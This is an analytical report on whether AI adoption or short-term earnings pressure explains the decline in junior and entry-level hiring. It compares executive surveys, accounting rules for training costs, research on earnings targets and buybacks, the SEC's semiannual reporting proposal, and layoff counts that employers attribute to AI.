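A survey that reports only how many firms are cutting jobs can make small cuts look large. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia to estimate the size of AI's effects. About 70% of their firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives reported that using AI had not affected employment over the past three years, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). On average, the executives forecast that AI would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. US executives forecast a 1.2% cut.

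The executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which makes sense if a freeze is cheaper and easier to reverse than a layoff. A company with 1,000 staff would lose seven jobs over three years, about five of them by not hiring. If 100 of the staff were juniors and all five missing hires were junior, the company would have 5% fewer juniors. The shortfall in the Stanford payroll data is much larger, at 19%, and most of it appeared before the executives were asked. Either a minority of firms is cutting much more deeply than the average, or much of the shortfall comes from causes that executives do not attribute to AI.

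Employees expected the opposite of what executives did. NBER reports that about 3,000 US workers, asked about their own firms, predicted that AI would raise employment by about 0.5%. Workers may not know their managers' plans, since a manager considering a hiring freeze has little reason to announce it. But neither group has a record of forecasting AI's effects, and executives' own experience so far gives them little basis for a forecast.

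Thomas Davenport, a writer on business analytics, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and found that only 2% of organizations had made large headcount cuts because of AI they had put to use. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, reports that almost 60% had already reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI's benefits. HRD reports the same survey differently, saying that 90% had reduced or frozen hiring and 60% had cut headcount in anticipation. The two accounts can't both be right about what the 60% measures.

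The "thirty times" in Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), comes from dividing 60% by 2%. These percentages aren't comparable, because the 2% covers only large cuts, whereas the 60% covers cuts of any size and, in the wording that HRD quotes, includes cuts that organizations have only planned. If another 18% had made small cuts after putting AI to use, for example, the ratio would be 3.

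This result differs sharply from Yotzov and colleagues' 90%, even though the two surveys took place within months of each other. The wording may explain part of the gap, because an executive who freezes hiring over what AI might do later could truthfully answer that using AI has had no effect on jobs. But it seems unlikely that a clear majority of ordinary firms are doing this. Yotzov and colleagues drew representative samples that included small firms, so their survey is the better guide to how common the practice is. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is still evidence that anticipatory cuts occur.

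Angelo (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Although 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, the reductions were not associated with higher returns on AI. Companies may have cut before AI was ready, or for other reasons.

### Surveys in which AI adds jobs

KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 100 chief executives of large US companies in almost the same weeks as Oliver Wyman. Of these, 55% expected to increase hiring over the next year as a direct result of AI, 36% expected no change and 9% expected reductions. These answers concern all staff, and since 61% also worried about finding enough technical AI specialists, many of the additional hires may be experienced engineers. A company that hires 50 such engineers and cancels 30 graduate places would count toward both KPMG's 55%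 and Oliver Wyman's 43%.

When KPMG surveyed chief executives about their main concern with AI's effect on developing leaders, 31% chose the loss of chances for early-career staff to build judgment, the most common answer. In a separate survey, KPMG found that 64% of organizations had already changed their approach to entry-level hiring, which could mean hiring more people, fewer people or different ones.

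Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 35% of chief executives in KPMG's global survey the previous summer planned AI-related reductions in some areas over the next two to five years. A company could expect to add people this year but need fewer in 2030, and the later forecast is the one that matters when hiring a junior who takes three years to pay off.

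Of the surveys with optimistic results, the most relevant to juniors is Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*. Strada asked nearly 1,500 US executives and senior recruiting managers directly about AI's effect on entry-level hiring. For 2025, 46% said AI had increased it and 13% said AI had decreased it. For 2026, 46% expected an increase and 17% a decrease. Economic conditions were the factor employers most often expected to reduce entry-level hiring, at 33%, compared with 16% for greater use of AI.

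Strada's sample leans toward firms that are still recruiting. All the respondents worked at organizations that hire entry-level employees, according to Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research*, so a company that had closed its graduate program might not appear. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) shows that the figures also cover only employers that had at least explored using AI. About half of the respondents were senior human resources staff, the CHRO Association reports, and they may see hiring differently from the chief executives who set budgets.

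Another survey of recruiters gives a much gloomier picture. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) reports that one in three of 600 recruiters said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. Because these recruiters described replacement already under way, the survey is evidence of substitution more than of cuts made in anticipation of AI. Employers that replace some entry-level roles may also be adding others.

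The surveys differ in wording and in who stands to gain from the results.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreacic and colleagues | Seniority mix over one to two years, with no mention of AI | 43% away from juniors, 17% toward them | Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, and the New York Stock Exchange |
| Rost and Stephany | AI's effect on entry-level hiring over two years | 31% fewer hires, 5.5% more | German Academic Exchange Service, through a scholarship |
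| Yotzov and colleagues | AI's effect on all employment over three years | 0.7% fewer jobs on average | A British research council, a US foundation and Stanford Impact Labs |
| Return on AI Institute | Cuts and hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI | Almost 60%, or more in one account | Scaled Agile, which sells training |
| KPMG | AI's effect on all hiring over one year | 55% more hiring, 9% reductions | KPMG, which advises companies on AI |
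| Strada Institute for the Future of Work | AI's effect on entry-level hiring in 2026 | 46% more hiring, 17% less | Strada, an education foundation |

The commercial sponsors could benefit from their results. Davenport and Srinivasan's report recommends training as the way to get value from AI, and ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* identifies Scaled Agile as the report's sponsor. KPMG benefits if clients believe that AI and employment can grow together, and Oliver Wyman benefits if clients believe their workforce needs reshaping. None of this proves bias, but the two surveys with research funding also have the clearest questions and the largest or most carefully drawn samples for their purpose. In both, most firms expected AI to have no effect on their employment or hiring, and those expecting cuts clearly outnumbered those expecting increases.

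Even careful surveys measure what employers intend to do, and intentions can change within months, as American employers' hiring plans for the class of 2023 did. Nobody has yet followed the same chief executives to see whether those who planned in early 2026 to hire fewer juniors did so, or whether AI was doing the juniors' work by then at the firms that cut hiring.

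## How pressure for short-term earnings can reduce junior hiring

A manager who cancels a graduate intake because AI may soon do the work is making a forecast, which may be right. A short-termist manager cancels the intake despite expecting the graduates to pay off, because their cost lowers this year's profit and investors will judge the manager on that profit.

### How the accounts treat a graduate

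If a company buys a machine for $100,000 and expects to use it for five years, it records the machine as an asset and deducts $20,000 from profit each year. Software is treated the same way, according to the Center On Executive Compensation's *Wharton Professor Calls for Required Human Capital Accounting Disclosure*. But if the company spends $100,000 on a graduate's pay and training, it has to deduct the whole amount immediately, even if most of the benefit comes later. HRM Asia's *How financial accounting is holding talent management back* explains that something counts as an asset only if the company owns it, and a company can't own its employees.

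Investors also have trouble seeing what a company spends on its staff. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Valuing Human Capital*, the accounting professor Daniel Taylor estimates that only about 15% of the US public companies that depend heavily on their staff report their labor costs. Suppose two software companies have the same sales, but one has higher costs and lower profit because it trains 500 graduates. An investor can't tell whether the extra spending is an investment or a waste. Taylor wants companies to report labor costs separately and state how much of that spending they consider an investment.

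Taylor's colleague Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues in *How Financial Accounting Screws Up HR* (2023) that these rules discourage training and encourage companies to lease workers from agencies. Agency workers often cost more, but they don't count as employees, so using them raises sales and profit per employee. Cappelli also points out that large companies now fill about 70% of their vacancies from outside. Those recruits cost up to 20% more than people promoted from within and perform worse for their first two years.

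### What 500 fewer graduates do to earnings per share

A hypothetical company has 200 million shares and expects to make $400 million after tax, or $2.00 a share. Analysts forecast $2.05. The company planned to hire 500 graduates. As in the earlier worked example, each costs $100,000 a year and produces work worth $60,000 in the first year. Pay makes up $70,000 of that cost, and the rest is mainly seniors' time.

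Canceling the intake saves $35 million in pay. If the graduates would have worked on internal projects that can wait, sales don't change and profit before tax rises by $35 million. If clients would have paid for the work, the company loses $30 million in sales, but seniors who no longer teach can earn back $15 million, so profit before tax rises by $20 million. With tax at 21%, earnings per share are as follows.

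| | Intake due in January | Intake due in July |
|---|---|---|
| The graduates' work can wait | $2.14 | $2.07 |
| Clients would have paid for it | $2.08 | $2.04 |

The company was going to miss the forecast by five cents. It now beats the forecast in three of the four cases and misses it by one cent in the fourth.

Each of these graduates was worth about $9,100 to the company over five years, so canceling the intake destroys about $4.6 million of value, or roughly two cents a share. But if investors valued the company at 20 times its earnings and mistook an extra eight cents a share in earnings for a lasting improvement, they would add about $1.60 to the share price. They could avoid the mistake if they knew how many graduates the company had hired, but the company doesn't have to disclose that number.

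If the company cancels the intake every year and clients would have paid for the work, profit before tax is $20 million higher in each of the first two years and about $10 million higher in the third. It is $2 million lower in the fourth year and $13 million lower in the fifth, so a chief executive who leaves after three years reports only the higher profits.

### Peter Cappelli's case

Cappelli thinks investors' demands for lower costs explain much of the cooling in white-collar hiring, although he also discussed economic uncertainty in a podcast for Knowledge at Wharton. He argues largely by ruling out other explanations. In slides for human resources managers, Cappelli (2026) lists the reasons that public companies, especially in technology, have given for layoffs. In 2025 they blamed overhiring during the pandemic. In 2026 they said AI was doing the work, then that it would do so later,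 and then that they needed the savings to pay for AI. He sees no evidence for the claims about AI.

Cappelli told the human resources body SHRM in May that "the companies that are laying off are not struggling," according to Stern Strategy Group (2026), which represents him as a speaker. He attributed the layoffs to investor pressure and a changed attitude toward labor. In January he told Fortune that executives are under enormous pressure to make AI work because investors love the idea, and that markets typically welcome layoffs.

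Cappelli's case study of Ricoh, a digital services company, suggests why AI is a poor way to raise this year's earnings. Ricoh used AI to process insurance claims, which at first cost three times as much as having employees do it. A team of six, half of them outside consultants, took a year to get the system working, and the consultants' fees came to about $500,000. The operation now handles about three times as much work, but staff fell only from 44 to 39. Cappelli says the AI fees of $200,000 a month exceed the old payroll for the task. A Ricoh vice president told Fortune that the new system costs about 15% less overall than the old one and broke even within a year.

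Even by Ricoh's figures, automation cost money before it saved any, while leaving vacancies open saves money from the first month. A manager who needs higher profits by December would therefore choose a hiring freeze, and might well cite AI as the reason.

Cappelli's argument is stronger on layoffs than on junior hiring. The Stanford payroll study offers evidence, though not proof, that AI has reduced junior employment. A profitable company may also cut jobs because it has found, or expects to find, a cheaper way to do the work. Strong profits suggest that a company didn't have to cut jobs, but they don't show why it did.

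### Where the 66% comes from

*66% of CEOs are freezing hiring while betting billions on AI* (Roy, 2026) reports that 66% of chief executives planned to freeze or cut hiring through the rest of 2026, citing a survey of more than 350 public-company chief executives and investors managing $19 trillion. That description fits a survey by Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives. But Teneo's *CEO and Investor Confidence Remains Strong Heading Into 2026 Despite Global Headwinds* reports nearly the opposite, that 67% of the chief executives expected to have more entry-level staff in 2026.

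The 66% probably comes from a much smaller event, a meeting of chief executives that the Yale School of Management organized in New York in December 2025. Cutter (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Companies Are Outlining Plans for 2026. Hiring Isn't One of Them* that 66% of the leaders polled there planned to dismiss workers or keep their teams the same size, while about a third planned to hire.

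A company that keeps its headcount constant still has to replace the people who leave, but few are leaving now. IBM's chief executive said that under 2% of its US staff were quitting, down from a usual 7%. A company of 10,000 that replaces everyone who quits would hire 700 people a year at a 7% quit rate and 200 at 2%. Its hiring would fall by about 70% even if its executives were no more focused on short-term earnings than before.

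Other surveys suggest that the 66% figure reasonably describes large companies' plans for total staff. Axios' *CEO sentiment improves despite gloomy hiring outlook* (2025) reports that in a Business Roundtable survey of chief executives of large US companies, 35% expected to employ fewer people and 40% expected to employ the same number. In the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025), over half of finance chiefs said their firms were replacing workers who left, and only 17% said their firms were laying off workers or leaving positions unfilled.

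None of these figures measures investor pressure. At the Yale meeting, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said chief executives all over the country had told him they weren't hiring because they were waiting to see which jobs AI could replace. That is a reason to cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Kreacic and colleagues found that 58% of chief executives ranked cost management among their top three priorities, but 67% named a source of growth as their top priority.

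Teneo's *CEO and Investor Outlook Survey* contains better evidence of investors' impatience. Of its 400 institutional investors, 53% expected AI projects to pay for themselves within six months, but only 16% of chief executives at companies with revenue of at least $10 billion thought they could manage that. The survey also found that 72% of chief executives and 76% of investors expected more investor activism in 2026, meaning campaigns by shareholders to change how a company is run. An executive who has to show a return on AI within two quarters can do so fastest by cutting payroll. The survey can't show whether executives have cut junior hiring for this reason, and most executives surveyed expected to employ more juniors.

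### What companies do when they are about to miss a target

Researchers have studied earnings pressure for more than 20 years, mostly through its effects on research and equipment spending. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. These answers are hypothetical, but few people would falsely admit to such choices.

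*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compares companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that just missed them. A company that beats a forecast by a cent should be much like one that misses by a cent, unless managers are taking steps to meet the forecast. Companies that just met forecasts had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterward than those that just missed. Managers who just missed received lower pay. In Terry's model, the pressure slows economic growth by only a tenth of a percentage point a year or less, and it benefits shareholders by restraining managers who would otherwise spend too freely.

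A company can also raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. If the hypothetical company is going to earn $408 million, or $2.04 a share, it can reach $2.05 by buying back about a million of its 200 million shares. At $40 each, that costs about $39 million, roughly a year's pay for 560 graduates. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund, 2016) compares companies that, without a buyback, would have just missed the earnings forecast with companies that would have just met it. Those about to miss were much more likely to buy back shares, and afterward they cut employment and investment. Of the best-designed studies, this one comes closest to measuring hiring, but it doesn't count junior employees separately.

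Managers' pay seems to matter too. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, 2017) uses the dates on which chief executives become free to sell shares they received as pay. Companies usually fix these dates years in advance, so the dates have little to do with how good current investment opportunities are. Growth in research and equipment spending fell in the quarters when many shares became sellable.

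*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) compares US companies listed on a stock exchange with private companies of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was concentrated in industries where share prices react sharply to earnings news, as the short-termist explanation predicts.

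Two later studies reached different conclusions. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard (2016) examined about 75,000 US natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less than listed ones when opportunities improved, and sold the expensive projects to listed firms. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used corporate tax returns, which cover private companies far better than commercial databases do. They found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Like junior hiring, research has late and uncertain returns, and lenders can't seize it as collateral. The tax data are therefore a fairly serious problem for the claim that listing makes companies neglect such spending.

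The evidence on workers is clearest for companies with powerful shareholders. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Hyunseob Kim (2015) used Census Bureau data to follow plants after activist hedge funds bought into the companies that owned them. The plants became more productive over the next three years, but workers' hours and wages stagnated. Antonio Falato, Hyunseob Kim and Till von Wachter, in *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* (2022), found that employment and payroll fell at workplaces whose parent companies came to have larger and more concentrated institutional shareholders. Productivity did not improve, which suggests that shareholders gained at workers' expense.

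Profit targets can affect payroll even at private firms. Bart Dierynck, Wayne Landsman and Annelies Renders (2012) found that private Belgian firms reporting profits at or just above zero raised labor costs less than other firms when business grew and cut them more when it shrank. Private owners, banks and tax offices also care whether a firm makes a loss.

No published study appears to have measured whether companies close to missing an earnings forecast hire fewer juniors or spend less on training. Training is hard to study partly because accounting rules don't require companies to report what they spend on it. Junior hiring is easier to study because the workforce records that Hosseini and Lichtinger used classify jobs by seniority. A researcher could match those records to analysts' forecasts and compare companies that narrowly met their forecasts with companies that narrowly missed them.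 For now, the link between earnings pressure and junior hiring rests on an analogy with research spending. Both have costs that come early, but a company can postpone a graduate intake by a year far more easily than it can restart a canceled laboratory.

### The case against short-termism

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, notes in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have accused US companies of sacrificing the future for short-term earnings since around 1980. If they had been right, profits should have suffered by then, but profits were close to record levels. Investors also put money into startups that will take years to earn anything. The law professor Mark Roe adds in *Missing the Target* (2022) that US research spending has risen as a share of the economy, and that investment in equipment was also weak in countries where stock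 markets have less influence.

Share prices can reflect profits expected far in the future. Amazon went public in 1997 and did not make an annual profit until 2003, yet investors kept funding it. The AI boom is another example. According to Cappelli's slides, Alphabet is investing $175 billion in AI, and most of the return must be years away.

These replies are convincing about companies in general, but less convincing about juniors. The economist's case for patient markets assumes that someone can recognize the investment. Investors can see Amazon's sales growth and Alphabet's research budget because the companies report them, but they can't see a graduate program. Kaplan's argument relies on profits, which would reflect a shortage of experienced staff only slowly. The steepest cuts to junior hiring at large technology companies are only a few years old, so any such shortage would hardly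 have affected profits yet.

### The debate over half-yearly reports

The United States has required listed companies to report quarterly since 1970. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, proposed letting them report less often, after a request from President Trump in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). Under the proposal, a company could file one half-year report in place of three quarterly ones (SEC, 2026, *Semiannual Reporting*).

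In its economic analysis of semiannual reporting, the SEC argues that quarterly reports lead managers to neglect long-term investment, such as equipment and research, according to a comment letter from CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation. The SEC also argues that voluntary earnings releases would keep investors informed and that lower costs would persuade more companies to list. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) presents the change mainly as a way to get companies to go public and stay public.

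The proposal drew more than 200,000 comment letters. In August, SEC chair Paul Atkins replied that many critics had misunderstood it, since companies could still report quarterly (Governance Intelligence, *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins*, 2026). Later that month, *The SEC's Broader Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a commentary for securities lawyers, anticipated that the SEC could move to adopt the rule within months. It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented the view of a group of Wharton professors that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

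Research on reporting frequency gives some support to each side. A review from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, concluded that less frequent reporting was well worth considering. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) found that US companies that began to report more often between the 1950s and 1970 then invested considerably less. But Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shiva Rajgopal (2017) found no clear change in investment after Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 or after it dropped the requirement in 2014. Fewer than a tenth of the British companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015.

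If US companies behaved the same way, analysts would keep forecasting quarterly earnings and managers would still have quarterly targets to meet. British companies have had no duty to report quarterly for 12 years, and large employers there have also cut graduate hiring. This gives little reason to hope the rule would help graduates.

### Cutting payroll to pay for AI

AI can reduce junior hiring even if it does none of the work juniors do. A company that buys AI servers pays for them upfront and deducts their cost from profit over the following years. To keep its profit margin steady, it has to save elsewhere, and leaving graduate jobs unfilled is one of the easiest ways to do that.

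Suppose a company with $10 billion in sales makes a $2 billion operating profit and buys $1 billion of servers every year, each lasting five years. Depreciation, the yearly deduction for the servers, rises by $200 million a year, from $200 million in the first year to $1 billion in the fifth, and then stays there. If sales are flat, the company has to cut other costs by another $200 million in each of those five years to hold its margin. Canceling 500 graduate jobs would provide about a sixth of the first year's cut.

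Under accounting rules, a dollar spent on servers reduces this year's profit by 20 cents, while a dollar spent on a graduate reduces it by a dollar. A manager protecting this year's margin would therefore choose the servers even if both were equally good investments. This advantage disappears once the deductions for several years' purchases accumulate, and pressure on payroll would be greatest then.

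Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has attributed the company's planned layoffs to its increased capital spending on AI. Meta planned about 8,000 cuts, according to Recruiting News Network's *The Dirty Secret Behind AI Layoffs According to Forrester*. Cappelli doubts Zuckerberg's explanation. He puts Meta's AI investment at $120 billion and its cash at $82 billion, and estimates that cutting 10,000 managers would save $2 billion a year after a one-time cost of $1 billion.

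At Cappelli's rate, 8,000 cuts would save Meta $1.6 billion a year, a little over 1% of its AI investment. The savings are somewhat larger relative to the investment's yearly effect on profit. If everything Meta bought lasted five years, the yearly deduction from profit would be $24 billion, and the savings would cover about 7% of it. Either way, the layoffs don't come close to paying for the AI. They may still help persuade investors that the company is controlling its costs, but that motive is closer to ordinary earnings pressure than to a shortage of money.

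Most employers pay for AI through subscriptions rather than buying servers. They deduct subscriptions immediately, just like wages, and the amounts are small. The heaviest AI spenders in the study by Kharazian and colleagues paid about $34 per employee a month when they started. For a firm of 1,000 people, that is about $408,000 a year, or the pay of six graduates. Lighter spenders paid less than a tenth as much. Subscriptions may cost more now, but at those prices they could not have forced the typical firm to cancel a graduate program.

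Axios reported that only 9% of the large-company chief executives KPMG surveyed planned to reduce their workforce this year because of AI investments. That group could include both companies where AI does the work and companies that need savings to pay for AI, so the share planning cuts purely to fund AI is probably smaller. However, the 9% would not include companies that cancel their graduate intake without reducing their total workforce.

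A company that cut junior jobs to pay for its AI project could look like one whose AI had replaced junior workers. But it would have no reason to make the deepest cuts in the jobs most exposed to AI, as the AI adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study did.

### Why exposed jobs, and why after 2022

Earnings pressure should reduce junior hiring in any occupation where training is expensive, whether or not AI can do the work. Registered nurses and many skilled tradespeople, for example, take a long time to become fully productive. But in the Stanford payroll data, which group occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, young workers' employment grew in the three least exposed fifths, which include nursing, and fell in the two most exposed.

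A defender of the short-termist explanation could argue that AI-exposed jobs differ from others in how long they can stay empty without hurting the business. A hospital without enough nurses has to close beds, and a trucking firm without drivers loses deliveries the same week, but a bank can go without 50 junior analysts for a year with little effect. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs whose work can wait. Many are in finance and technology, where large listed companies are common, while hospitals and building firms are more often nonprofit or privately owned. On this view, AI exposure partly identifies the jobs that managers can leave empty without losing sales this quarter.

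That is a plausible explanation for the difference between industries, but it accounts less well for differences within a single company. In Sweden, employment of young people fell in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer, where both are under the same shareholder pressure. In the United States, losses were larger in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and a manager protecting earnings has no obvious reason to cut more in those occupations. Short-term pressure would explain these patterns only if the work in those jobs were also the easiest to postpone, and nobody has tested that.

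Some of the employers that cut back are not publicly traded. The Big Four accounting firms are partnerships, and some large professional services firms have reported lower demand for graduates. If SignalFire is right, startups have cut graduate hiring too. Partners also have a reason to think short term, since one who retires in three years will not benefit from a graduate who takes four to become profitable. But that pressure doesn't come from the stock market, so rules on quarterly reporting would not change it.

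Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. American companies have deducted training costs immediately and reported earnings quarterly for decades, including in 2021 and 2022, when technology companies were hiring many graduates. These practices alone can't explain the later drop in junior hiring, so either the pressure must have increased or something else must have made junior roles easier to cut.

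The pressure on technology companies increased in 2022. Interest rates rose, share prices fell, and investors who had paid for growth began to ask for profits. Zuckerberg called 2023 Meta's "year of efficiency." This timing fits the early fall in junior hiring well, including the part that came before capable AI tools. Short-termism would also explain Meng and Chen's finding that young workers in the same industries fared about as badly after 2001 and 2008.

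Earnings pressure explains the later years much less well. Cappelli himself stresses that corporate earnings were strong by 2026, and a company comfortably beating its forecasts has little need to cancel a round of junior hiring to meet them. If earnings pressure had caused most of the decline, young workers in exposed jobs should have begun to catch up as profits and share prices recovered. Instead, they fell further behind through June 2026. Spending on AI equipment could have renewed the pressure at the few companies that build data centers, but most young people in exposed occupations work elsewhere.

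## What firms tell investors about AI and job cuts

Investors can influence both a listed company's decision to cut jobs and the reason it gives. They may demand lower costs, and Cappelli blames this pressure for much of the cooling in white-collar hiring. They may also prefer some reasons to others. A company with falling sales could lay off 500 people to save money, then tell investors that AI has taken over their work. That would be AI washing even if no investor had asked for job cuts. Another company might lay off 500 people purely to please investors and call it a reorganization, without mentioning AI. A stated reason is useful evidence only if companies whose AI really has taken over work are much more likely to name AI than companies that cut for other reasons.

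### How many layoffs companies blame on AI

Most news reports about AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. Nobody verifies the reasons, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. The categories also overlap, so an employer that closes an office after a bad year and moves some of its work to AI could truthfully blame the closure, the economy or AI. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers blamed closings for 178,531 cuts and restructuring for 128,255, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025).

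Employers first cited AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023, and they blamed it for about 17,000 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined. The number then rose sharply.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

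The March figure comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the last two rows come from the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Rim reported in *AI was the top reason cited for US job cuts* that AI was the most cited reason in March, April and May. By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason for the year, with 130,531 cuts against about 121,400 for AI.

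The number of job cuts employers blamed on AI fell 97% between May and October. AI did not become less capable over those months, so the count cannot be tracking how much work AI does. A few large announcements seem to drive it. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts in May, almost the same number as employers blamed on AI that month, although the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the companies naming AI in November included consumer goods makers and insurers.

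Some of these cuts are also years away. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the monthly count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near term from later ones. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That plan relies on automation the company has yet to install, so the cut is at least partly anticipatory.

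Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Challenger's total through October was about 193,000. For October alone, Goldman counted about 1,200 and Challenger 1,265. The two counts probably rest on many of the same announcements, so their agreement is little help in judging whether the companies were telling the truth.

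Both totals are small compared with ordinary job losses. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 come to less than 1% of job losses in that period. The comparison is rough because many small employers lay people off without announcing it.

### Why a company might blame AI wrongly

In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics made the best-known case that some companies engage in AI washing. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm suspected some of them of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story." Crediting AI lets a company sound modern and efficient instead of admitting to weak demand or past overhiring.

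Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) supports the suspicion that firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs. It found that employers cited traditional reasons for layoffs far more often than AI, and that productivity was generally not accelerating, as it should if AI were replacing workers at scale. The first finding is now out of date, because AI became the most cited reason two months later. It also fit the argument poorly at the time, since employers would probably have cited AI for more than 5% of their cuts in 2025 if it were such an attractive excuse.

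The productivity test is better, but it can't detect the loss of junior jobs. In the Stanford payroll data, the exposed occupations are short of about 120 young workers for every 1,000 that firms employed in 2022. Young workers make up less than a tenth of all staff, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of jobs, spread over more than three years. If AI did all the missing workers' work, output per worker would grow only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster, and less than that if juniors produce less than the average employee. Ordinary swings in productivity would hide a change of that size.

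Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also described this motive in an interview for *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026). Chief executives have had to deal with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain policy, on top of the pandemic hiring boom and higher interest rates. Gimbel doubts that any of them would tell shareholders they had misjudged all this and then ask for continued trust, when it is much easier to say that the world is changing quickly and the company is adapting.

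Gimbel's team found that the mix of jobs Americans hold had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release, and that people from AI-exposed occupations were not staying unemployed longer. These findings make it unlikely that AI had caused mass layoffs by early 2026, but they can't show whether a particular company gave a false reason for cutting jobs. They also provide little evidence about graduates who never got a first job.

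Companies have told investors convenient stories about layoffs before. Cappelli described research on "phantom layoffs," which companies announced to lift their share prices but never carried out. The announcements stopped lifting prices a few decades ago, when investors noticed. Challenger's count would include phantom layoffs because it records announcements.

*The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports a Harris Poll for the career services company INTOO in which nearly 70% of workers thought companies often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs. In the same poll, 76% thought better management could have avoided most recent layoffs. The poll measures distrust of employers. Most employees never see the budget or the discussion behind a layoff, so managers' own admissions would be far stronger evidence of AI washing.

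### Why a company might keep quiet about AI

Blaming AI for layoffs can also hurt a company. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, analyzed millions of Glassdoor employee reviews with colleagues. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced AI layoffs, and that fear for their jobs was their harshest complaint. Companies whose staff felt better about AI were also more productive, though the more productive companies may simply be better places to work. A company that wants its remaining staff to adopt AI therefore has a reason to give another explanation for layoffs. Customers may object too, since half of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI.

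Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, during a large expansion of its AI business, and said it was reducing bureaucracy. Arab Times (2026) lists Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that are cutting thousands of jobs while investing billions in AI, but doesn't explicitly connect the cuts to the investment. An outsider can't tell whether such a company is hiding AI's role in its cuts or telling the truth. Meta has linked its cuts to the cost of AI. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for people's jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves.

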